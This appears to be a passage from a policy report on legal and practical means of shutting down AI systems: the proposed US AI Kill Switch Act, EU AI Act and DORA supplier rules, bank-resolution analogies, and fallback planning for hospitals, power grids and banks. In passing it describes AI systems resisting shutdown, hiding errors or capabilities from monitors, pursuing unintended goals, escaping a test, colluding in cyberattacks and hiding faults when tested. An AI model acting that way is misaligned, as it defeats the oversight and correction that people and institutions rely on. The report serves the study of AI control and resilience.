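No American AI law gives a public authority the power to stop a running system, and in June 2026 the government had to rely on export controls to restrict Fable 5. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026, would change this. By early October, according to Perez, the bill had one cosponsor and had gone to a House subcommittee but had not passed. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

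The bill would apply to companies that give others access to a large AI system and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The bill would not cover the hospital group, which only uses AI. Its supplier earns $1 billion a year, which meets the revenue threshold, but a specialised scan reader would probably have cost far less than $100 million to train. The supplier might still be covered if it had built the scan reader on a large general model.

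Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut it down completely. The homeland security secretary would write the detailed rules. When there was evidence of a credible risk, the secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill therefore gives unusual weight to dependence, though the secretary could still decide not to require backups.

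The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Any of these would count:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
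- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires actual harm, so the government would not always have to wait for a disaster. If a covered AI system had hidden its errors from a monitoring program, the secretary could act before any patient died. But suspicion would not be enough. The 14 per cent chance of misalignment in the earlier example could justify a shutdown on a comparison of costs, but would hardly support a finding that an incident had occurred. Events during structured testing don't count either, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026.

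An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to weigh the disruption the order would cause. A 2024 California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required AI developers to consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it.

A company that received an order would have to warn users as far as practicable and preserve the model and its records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, sets no conditions for restarting the system and doesn't settle who pays for the disruption.

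The fine for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from its models would take in $100 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than shutting them down. But the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI?

Legal powers matter only if they are what people lack when an AI system does harm. Perez's study examined 1,213 incidents using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It found that the AI was not stopped in 972 of them, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of those cases, someone could have stopped the AI but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

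Institutions made most of the decisions to stop AI systems in the cases where a stop did happen. Companies or other private bodies made 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies 58 and courts 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems, and automatic cutoffs inside the AI system accounted for the remaining 32.

The results were different for the kinds of systems that could run a hospital or a power grid. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where the AI acted with little supervision, and in 51 of the 64 where the harm was physical. New legal powers would achieve little for such systems unless someone also built a way to stop them.

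Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without access to each other's answers. They agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using his own judgement and rules he had fixed in advance. Those rules settled the remaining doubtful cases against his argument. He also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed and changed the answer in five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake.

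The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. He used this rule to settle 78 disagreements between the models. Counting those cases as technical gaps instead would reduce the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. The models had also applied the rule in hundreds of other cases, so a different rule could reduce the share much further.

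The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AI, because a system stopped in time may never get into the database, and Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. His categories also don't show whether anyone left a system running because the consequences of stopping it would have been too serious. The study is therefore better evidence that powers and switches are missing than that dependence keeps people from using them.

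### An AI that balances a power grid

Suppose a grid company in an EU country uses an AI system to tell power stations and batteries, every few seconds, how much electricity to supply. Engineers discover that the AI has been misreporting spare capacity, and nobody can explain why.

The AI Act's stop-button rule might not apply. AI used in electricity supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component", a term the Act defines to include parts whose failure endangers people. But one of the Act's explanatory notes describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. On that reading, an AI system might be exempt because the grid couldn't run without it.

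If the rule does apply, several organisations could stop the AI or order someone else to.

| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid company | Suspend the AI, as the Act requires if it has reason to suspect a risk | It judges the evidence itself |
| AI supplier | Correct, disable or recall the system | It may not know what the grid needs |
| National market regulator | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | It may have to give the company up to 15 working days |
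| European Commission | Require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model | This helps only if the AI is built on one |
| Cloud provider | Cut off the servers | No law in Perez's survey covers this |

The grid company would probably have to decide, because only its engineers would know how to stop the AI without causing a blackout. Cutting the power to a running chemical plant can cause an explosion, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Perez points out that when an American court closes a dangerous workplace, the law lets the necessary staff stay to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". The grid company could similarly start its older control software, bring more power stations into reserve and hand over one region at a time before switching off the AI.

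Whether an electricity company can switch off its AI and keep the power on depends on what backup it has kept. Suppose the country uses 40 gigawatts of electricity, and the older software needs 3 gigawatts of spare capacity because its forecasts are less accurate. If the company has 3 gigawatts spare, customers may notice only a higher bill. If it has 2, then on a bad evening it may have to cut off up to 1 gigawatt of demand (2.5 per cent of the total), rotating the cuts among customers. If it has scrapped the older software, switching off the AI could black out the whole country.

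#### Who would pay for a blackout?

The AI Act provides for fines but has no rules on who compensates the victims of a blackout. That would depend on contracts and national law. The grid company would be most exposed to claims if it hadn't prepared a fallback. Even then, many victims might get nothing, because courts and legislators often limit what utilities have to pay when one failure harms millions of people. After New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant who fell on a dark staircase sued the electricity company. In 1985 the state's highest court rejected his claim because his landlord, not he, had bought the electricity for the stairs.

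The AI's supplier might be liable too. New EU rules treat software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, and make its manufacturer liable, even without negligence, if a defect injures someone or damages private property. The rules don't cover a factory's lost production. If a regulator had ordered the stop and the AI turned out to be harmless, national law would determine whether the government owed anyone compensation.

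#### Which rule prevails?

Neither the AI Act nor the two continuity directives says which should prevail in this situation, but they conflict less than they seem to. The directives require the company to make proportionate preparations to keep the electricity supply going, but not to keep any particular AI running. The duty to suspend a risky AI system has no exception for essential services, but it doesn't require the company to cut off the electricity, so a company with a working fallback can obey both.

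A company without a fallback has arguably broken its continuity duty even before anyone finds a fault in the AI. Once someone finds a fault, it is too late for enforcing that duty to help. Officials would then probably leave the AI on, whatever the AI Act requires, because switching it off would certainly cause a blackout, while the AI might do no harm.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service while AI is off. Each sector would have its own minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Regulators would also need plans that didn't rely on the systems they might have to stop. EU electricity rules already require national grid operators to keep a second control room in a different place and be able to move there within three hours. A similar rule for AI could require the company in the example to keep its older software working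 and find the third gigawatt of spare capacity before relying on the AI.

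## What do rules for banks and critical technology suppliers do about firms too important to lose?

If a grid company has scrapped its older software, officials have little choice but to keep its AI running. Large banks have put governments in a similar position for decades. A bank is *too big to fail* when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. Governments now have rules for closing a failing bank without stopping its payments, and newer rules that require banks to be able to leave their technology suppliers. The supplier rules are more useful for an AI shutdown, but they mostly assume that a bank can move to another supplier while the old one keeps working.

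### How expected rescues encourage risk

In May 1984, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. The federal deposit insurer normally guaranteed only the first $100,000 of each deposit, but it promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and lenders in full, partly because about 2,300 smaller banks had money there. Shareholders lost almost everything and the top managers lost their jobs, but lenders lost nothing. A regulator then suggested to Congress that the eleven largest banks would get similar protection, and Representative Stewart McKinney remarked that the country had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail".

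Officials may have overestimated the danger. A congressional study found that even if Continental's creditors had lost 60 per cent of their money, only 27 of the smaller banks would have become insolvent. But nobody had worked this out during the run, when officials had to decide.

In September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Banks largely stopped lending to each other. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed other firms against losses too large for those firms to absorb. Within weeks, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund.

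Rescues like these encourage banks to take risks. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its owners' money and $95 billion of borrowed money, and can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 billion or lose $15 billion. The bet loses $2.5 billion on average. But the owners can lose only their $5 billion, so they gain $2.5 billion on average, while the lenders bear the other $10 billion of the loss if the bet fails. Lenders would normally refuse to fund such a bet or charge much more interest, but they have no reason to do either if they expect taxpayers to repay them.

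Users of an AI system can make the same mistake as the lenders. Suppose a fallback costs the imaginary hospital group $2 million a year and would save it $150 million in a shutdown, and the chance of a shutdown is 2 per cent a year. The fallback is worth $3 million a year on average, so the group should pay for it. But if managers believe the government would exempt hospitals from three shutdowns out of four, the fallback is worth only $750,000 a year to them, and they will drop it. If every hospital does this, none can cope without the AI, and the government will have to exempt them.

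### Closing a bank without closing its cash machines

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments looked for a way to let large banks fail. Regulators now require the biggest banks to prepare for *resolution*, an orderly process in which officials take control of a failing bank, keep its essential functions running and close or sell the rest. Each bank's resolution plan identifies the services customers can't do without, such as payments and access to deposits, and the staff and computer systems those services depend on.

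A *bail-in* makes a bank's investors cover its losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans, funded by $80 billion of deposits, $14 billion of special bonds and $6 billion of shares. If it loses $10 billion, officials cancel the shares, which absorbs $6 billion, and write off $4 billion of the bonds. They turn the remaining $10 billion of bonds into new shares. The bank can open on Monday with its deposits intact, owned by the former bondholders.

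The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, published its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* in 2021. It found that large banks had become more resilient, that investors expected less government support for them, and that the reforms' benefits outweighed their costs. It also found that obstacles to closing a large bank remained, and that governments had continued to support some failing banks.

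A harder test came in March 2023, when customers of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse were withdrawing money rapidly. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion Swiss francs, although resolution would probably have left them with nothing, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. The authorities did write off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the resolution plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

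An FSB review later that year concluded that resolution would have been a workable alternative, though it found legal problems with bailing in bondholders abroad and a need for more emergency lending. Both judgements are hard to check because nobody tried the plan. Officials who had spent years preparing to close a large bank declined to do it when markets were already nervous. The takeover also left Switzerland with a bank whose assets were about twice the country's annual output. An AI regulator might likewise prefer to move a suspect supplier's customers to its largest competitor, which would make the competitor even harder to switch off.

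### Would a government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for data centres and chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman then said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*.

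The same article describes how the damage from OpenAI's failure might spread. OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1 trillion, much of it with a small group of companies that also do business with one another. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that other companies were buying chips partly because they feared being left behind. If OpenAI got into trouble, they would buy fewer, and economic growth would slow. The chips also serve as security for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in their value would hurt lenders.

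The sums have grown since. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it doesn't measure what would be lost if AI disappointed. But it shows that many builders, lenders and electricity companies would want the government to act if it did.

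There are good reasons to think that an AI company could fail without a rescue. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that the others could replace one that failed. Singh also doubted that the government would step in. A bank can collapse in days when its depositors all try to withdraw money that it has lent to others. An AI company doesn't hold its customers' savings, and if it goes bankrupt it still has its models, which it can sell or keep charging for. When the telecoms company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, its investors lost billions of dollars, but its network kept carrying calls and internet traffic.

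This argument is strong when an AI company runs out of money. It is weaker for a safety shutdown, in which the models themselves have to stop, and weaker still if competitors' models may share the fault. Investors might also react to such a shutdown by selling shares in every AI company. Part of the fall in share prices would only move wealth between people or correct prices that had been too high. Not all of it should therefore count towards the cost of the shutdown, though officials would probably worry about the fall anyway.

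### New owners, same model

Bank resolution works because a failing bank's problem is usually its losses, while services such as its payments system still work. Officials can replace the owners, keep those services running and end up with a sound bank. This would not fix a misaligned model, because the service that resolution keeps running is itself the source of the danger. If officials replaced the owners of the company that supplies the hospital's scan reader, the scan reader would still hide the same errors.

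Resolution planning could still help if regulators applied it to the work the model does instead of to the model. The plan for the hospital would protect the reading of urgent scans and name who would read them once the AI was off. A rough equivalent of a bail-in would be to make suppliers hold money in reserve to compensate customers after a shutdown. Their investors would then have a reason to ask how easily those customers could manage without the product.

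Stopping an AI system would be harder to time than resolving a failing bank. Officials usually resolve banks over a weekend, when markets are closed, and they know by Friday roughly how much money is missing. Hospitals have no such pause, and investigators might still be unsure what was wrong with the AI long after they had stopped it.

### What EU law asks of a bank that wants to leave

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. It requires them to have a way to exit each important technology contract, which most of the continuity laws for hospitals and power companies do not require.

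Suppose a bank pays an outside supplier for an AI system that checks every payment for fraud. If the checks support a "critical or important" function, as they surely would, Article 28 requires the bank to:

- have an exit strategy that allows for the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending;
- be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service;
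- write the exit plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically;
- identify alternatives, and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back into the bank;
- have contingency measures that keep the business going in the meantime.

The bank's contract must also let it leave on certain grounds, including when its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs. A bank that found unexplained gaps in its AI's error reports could probably use this ground without proving that the system was misaligned.

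Article 29 covers *concentration risk*, the danger that many organisations will fail together because they rely on the same few suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important service, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank would have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

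Article 29 still allows a bank to sign the contract. Each bank also assesses only its own contracts, which makes it hard to detect when every bank has chosen the same supplier. A bank that spends 5 per cent of its technology budget with an AI company may reasonably consider itself diversified, even if all its competitors spend 5 per cent there too.

Under Article 28, a bank can meet its duty to have an alternative by arranging to switch to another AI system. That is enough if one supplier fails, but not if every AI system of that kind has to stop. The law's contingency measures might cover that case, but the law does not expressly require a bank to be able to check payments without AI.

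### The suppliers that regulators supervise directly

Because individual banks can't see the whole market, DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical (the UK term is *critical third party*). The authorities look at how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how much those customers rely on it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. They also count indirect reliance through subcontractors.

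The authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025, using the lists of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, as CNMV, Spain's market regulator, explains in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025). The 19 include cloud, data-centre and network companies and makers of financial software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA*. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but it omits Cloudflare, whose failure disrupted websites around the world on the day of the announcement.

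On 13 July 2026, the UK began directly supervising its first critical suppliers, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

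| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers the rules can cover | Technology suppliers | Any supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Dedicated AI developers among them | None | None |
| Strongest measure | Order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier | Bar the supplier from serving financial firms |

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December, the Treasury had designated the largest cloud companies but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. These designations still cover some AI supply, because Google also builds AI models and the big cloud companies sell access to models from other developers.

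The EU may act first. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

A company might welcome supervision because it reassures customers. Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to argue that banks can rely partly on the regulators' checks. Doing so would be risky because banks remain legally responsible for managing their suppliers. An official label of "critical" could also convince investors that the government would never let the company stop operating, much as the remark about eleven banks did in 1984.

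Supervision might not catch a misaligned model. The FCA says that UK oversight covers only the resilience of the services suppliers provide to financial firms. A regulator looking for interruptions might see little reason to worry about an AI system that answered every request on time while hiding its mistakes. If someone else found the fault, regulators could still use the EU and UK measures in the last row of the table to keep a suspect model out of the financial system. But these measures are penalties for suppliers that break the rules or reject advice, and regulators might be slow to use them in an emergency.

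Regulators may also have less power over foreign companies than the lists imply. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list included some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

### Would the exit plans work?

Supervisors have published more about how often suppliers cause trouble than about how well banks could leave them. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) says that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* says the European Central Bank (ECB) found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a supplier. Neither figure shows how many of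 the affected banks had a usable exit plan. No supervisor seems to have published a test in which a large bank actually stopped using an important AI supplier.

Moving to a new supplier can go badly even after years of preparation. In April 2018, the British bank TSB transferred its customers' accounts from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. TSB chose the weekend, and the old systems were still working. The new platform failed under the load, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to online banking, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million, partly for poor management of the supplier that ran the new platform. A bank that had only discussed its exit plan in a meeting would be unlikely to do better at short notice.

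DORA requires "sufficient" testing, but Article 28 doesn't define the term. For an AI system that checks payments for fraud, a useful test would run a day's real payments through the replacement and compare its results with the original's. The test should also measure how long the switch takes, since a replacement that needs three weeks of adjustment is little help when the original has just stopped.

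#### The old supplier may have to stop too soon

DORA requires contracts for important services to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to a replacement. This protects the bank if the supplier wants to leave the market or raise its prices. In a safety shutdown, however, the old system may have to stop the same day. A bank with a well-tested six-month exit plan would then have to rely on its contingency measures alone for most of those six months.

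Regulators could let the suspect system run during the transition, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but that would leave the danger in place. A bank's contingency measures therefore have to last roughly as long as the transition in its exit plan.

#### Everyone leaves at once

Suppose ten banks each send 10 million payments a day to one company's fraud checker, and the company's only competitor can handle only 30 million more a day. Each bank could test its exit plan and succeed, because the competitor can take on 10 million. But if all ten banks have to leave on the same day, the competitor can serve only three of them.

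The shortage might not last, because a cloud company could run the competitor's model on many of the computers left idle when the suspect model was shut down. But the banks would still need engineers to connect their systems and check the results, and the competitor would have a limited number to send. Supervisors could find this problem before a shutdown by counting how many of the banks' exit plans name the same replacement. They could then require some of the banks to choose another, or pay the competitor to hold more capacity.

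#### Suppliers behind suppliers

Two fraud checkers from different companies may both run on the same AI model. A bank that uses one and names the other as the replacement in its exit plan has no real alternative if that model has to be shut down. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must consider the developers of underlying models even when they buy through another software company.

DORA's contract lists should help regulators trace such connections. From 18 March 2027, firms covered by new UK rules will have to submit similar lists every year, according to Morrison Foerster. The lists will be useful only if they name the model as well as the software company that sells it. They must also be current, because the company may change the model behind its product from one month to the next.

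#### What European supervisors say about frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities issued *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, a statement on the most advanced AI models. It is mainly about attackers using AI to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' computers, including systems that many banks share. It does not discuss how a bank would manage if regulators had to withdraw its own AI model.

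Some of its suggestions would help with that anyway. The authorities warn that continuity plans often assume only one system will fail, and suggest planning and testing for several failing together. They also suggest listing all technology (including AI components), tracing what depends on what, and making sure backups are not exposed to the same risks as the main systems. A bank that applied this last suggestion to its AI would not choose a backup built on the same model.

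These are examples, not new requirements, and the statement places no new legal duties on AI suppliers either. In *Frontier AI and DORA*, however, the law firm Goodwin expects banks to question these suppliers more closely about subcontractors, continuity arrangements and how their models can fail. The authorities plan to examine in 2027 how well critical suppliers are prepared for AI-related threats, but those examinations won't directly cover Anthropic or OpenAI unless the authorities first designate them as critical.

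In November 2026, the ECB recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to the Luxembourg news outlet Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This advice is closer to what a shutdown would require. A second region would help in an outage, but in a safety shutdown, firms would need a second supplier with a different model.

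## How can a working alternative be kept ready?

A hospital or bank can turn to a second supplier's model in an emergency only if it has connected and tested that model beforehand. Preparing a fallback means listing the tasks that rely on AI, deciding how long each can stop, choosing what will take over, keeping enough of it available, rehearsing the switch, and agreeing on the conditions for restarting the AI. Few organisations seem to have done much of this. Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) reports that a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, found most banks unprepared to stop a faulty AI model or report its failure.

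### Which tasks, and for how long?

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sets out a method for financial firms that would suit a hospital equally well. A firm lists every AI component behind each important service, including AI inside products it bought for other reasons. It then asks how much the service would suffer without each component and what could take over. Shelby calls a component *substitutable* if another model or supplier could replace it in reasonable time, *degradable* if the service could fall back on manual work or simpler software, and *irreducible* if it has no workable fallback. An important service that relies on an irreducible component needs attention first.

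Each task also needs a limit on how long it can be interrupted. At the imaginary hospital group, managers might allow prescription checks to stop for up to one hour and the sorting of waiting lists for up to two weeks. A fallback that takes a day to start would then be acceptable for the waiting lists but too slow for the prescription checks.

Time limits would miss a system that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. The hospital could mix 100 old scans with known results into the AI's work each week, and switch to the fallback if the AI got more than a set number wrong. The hospital should not rely on the AI to report its own errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires monitoring tools to stay independent of the system they monitor.

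### Four kinds of fallback

The main alternatives differ in how fast they can take over, how well they do the work and how likely they are to share the suspect model's fault. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Quality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same provider | Minutes, if the provider still runs it | Usually somewhat worse | Low |
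| Another provider's model | Minutes if already connected and tested, weeks if not | Similar, with different mistakes | Moderate |
| Conventional software | Minutes, if someone has maintained it | Good on routine cases, poor on unusual ones | High |
| People | Hours to call in, years to train | Good if they are in practice, but slow | Highest |

An earlier model is the easiest alternative, as Cosmic's customers found when Fable 5 was withdrawn. NEPIC, a British industry group, later advised businesses to consider using older models from the start, because newer and more powerful ones are more likely to need a kill switch. But providers retire old models, so a customer relying on one should have a contract that keeps it available.

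Having more suppliers helps only if the customer knows what each one's model can do. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models did not grow to match.

A customer can also keep an open model on its own computers, where no provider can withdraw it. A Chinese open model released in June 2026 reportedly matched Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*. But if the open model itself turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

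The best fallback may combine people with simpler software. Suppose the hospital group handles 5,000 prescriptions a day and its pharmacists can check 2,000 of them. An older program that only looks for wrong doses and known drug interactions might clear another 2,500 routine ones. The pharmacists might manage the remaining 500 with overtime.

### When the fallback has the same fault

In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement of Bellevue Hospital in New York. The hospital's backup generators were safe on the 13th floor, but the pumps that supplied their fuel were in the basement. Staff and National Guard troops carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients.

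AI models can also share a weakness because they use the same training method, cloud host or data. For example, two models trained on the same mislabelled scans may miss the same tumours.

Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden fault, and half of these faults come from the training method. If the hospital finds such a fault in its main model, an unrelated fallback has a 1 per cent chance of having one, while a fallback trained by the same method has about a 50 per cent chance.

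The hospital can test for some shared weaknesses by running old scans through both models. If each model misses 400 of 10,000 known tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have only about 16 misses in common. Some extra overlap is normal because certain tumours are hard for anyone to see, but 200 shared misses would suggest a shared weakness. This test would not reveal a fault that both models hide when they detect that they are being tested.

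### The "safe fallback" proposal

Under a proposal called *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to plan how to switch each important use quickly to a weaker but more trustworthy model or to a system without AI. Its analogy is requiring hospitals to have backup power.

Its example, written when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, concerns a company that uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch an attack. It notifies customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefence and immediately redirects their requests to GPT-4, rewording the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also becomes stricter about possible attempts to bypass GPT-4's safeguards, and the company's security experts provide extra monitoring. OpenAI restores GPT-5 once it has stopped the threat, analysed it and fixed the cause. OpenAI and its customers have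 worked out and tested these steps beforehand.

Switching to a weaker model is already routine for some requests. Claude Fable 5 had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Sending every request to the weaker model is a bigger step because it needs enough computers to handle them all.

The proposal is harder to apply to cyberdefence than to reading medical scans, because tumours stay the same while attackers might be using the newest AI. GPT-4 might also share GPT-5's fault, and the proposal leaves the choice of a trustworthy fallback mostly to future research. The idea was tentative and came from about 15 hours' thought, but it seems sound as a way to get through the first few days while people arrange something better.

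### Keeping the fallback in working order

Shelby argues that human oversight protects a service only if the organisation employs enough people, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", even if it is written into the plan. A real fallback can also become fictional gradually. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and keeps a staffed call centre as the fallback. Managers may keep cutting the call centre until it can no longer take over.

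Many people still do some of their work without AI. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which more than 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work manually. But they could choose which tasks to do by hand, so this doesn't show that they could do all their tasks that way.

Airlines have faced a similar problem since autopilots took over most flying. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, both during departures and arrivals and when their airspeed readings are unreliable. Practising with unreliable airspeed readings is particularly useful because, when pilots rely on autopilots, their ability to keep track of the flight tends to decline more than their dexterity.

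The hospital's radiologists could practise by reading 50 of each day's 1,000 scans before seeing the AI's answer. If each of these took ten minutes instead of five, the practice would add just over four hours of work a day across the whole group. The radiologists' readings would also give the hospital an independent check on the AI.

People taking over need records they can trust. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records where an AI agent cannot change them, and testing that staff can restore them. Because stopping an agent does not undo the orders it has already sent, he also recommends delaying certain actions so that a person can cancel them before they become final. The hospital might hold the AI's large drug orders for an hour, but it could not sensibly delay a warning about a patient's heart.

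### What hospitals learn from switching off their computers

American hospitals must run their emergency generators under load for 30 minutes every month and for four hours every three years. The monthly test shows whether a generator starts, and the longer one can reveal overheating.

Hospitals also prepare for losing their electronic records. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a hospital with 1,936 inpatients switched off its main information system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff used one emergency program to look up records and another to prescribe. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. This is encouraging, but the hospital had warned every department and chosen 2 am, when there is little work. The test also provides little evidence about working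 on paper, because the fallback was other software.

An unplanned IT failure at King's College Hospital in London lasted eight hours. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that the intensive care unit's plan for moving to paper kept its service going. The hospital as a whole had no such plan, so staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server had failed. A ward that is ready for a shutdown may still lose time if the departments around it are not.

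After a cyberattack disabled a general hospital's computers, *When all computers shut down* offered other hospitals a checklist that includes blank paper records in every department, training in manual procedures, spare laptops and simulated attacks. Managers also need a way to reach staff if computers fail, because the hospital had kept its contact lists on the computers that failed. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, advises testing fallbacks with the people who deliver care. A pharmacist, for example, may notice within ten minutes that a paper form has no space for allergies.

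### Drills for AI

Most AI exercises have rehearsed what officials would decide in a crisis, and few have tested whether anyone could work without AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour scenario four times. Participants played the US president's national security advisers, responding to a huge cyberattack that turned out to come from AI agents beyond anyone's control. Many concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out.

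Shamir, van Soest and colleagues held similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

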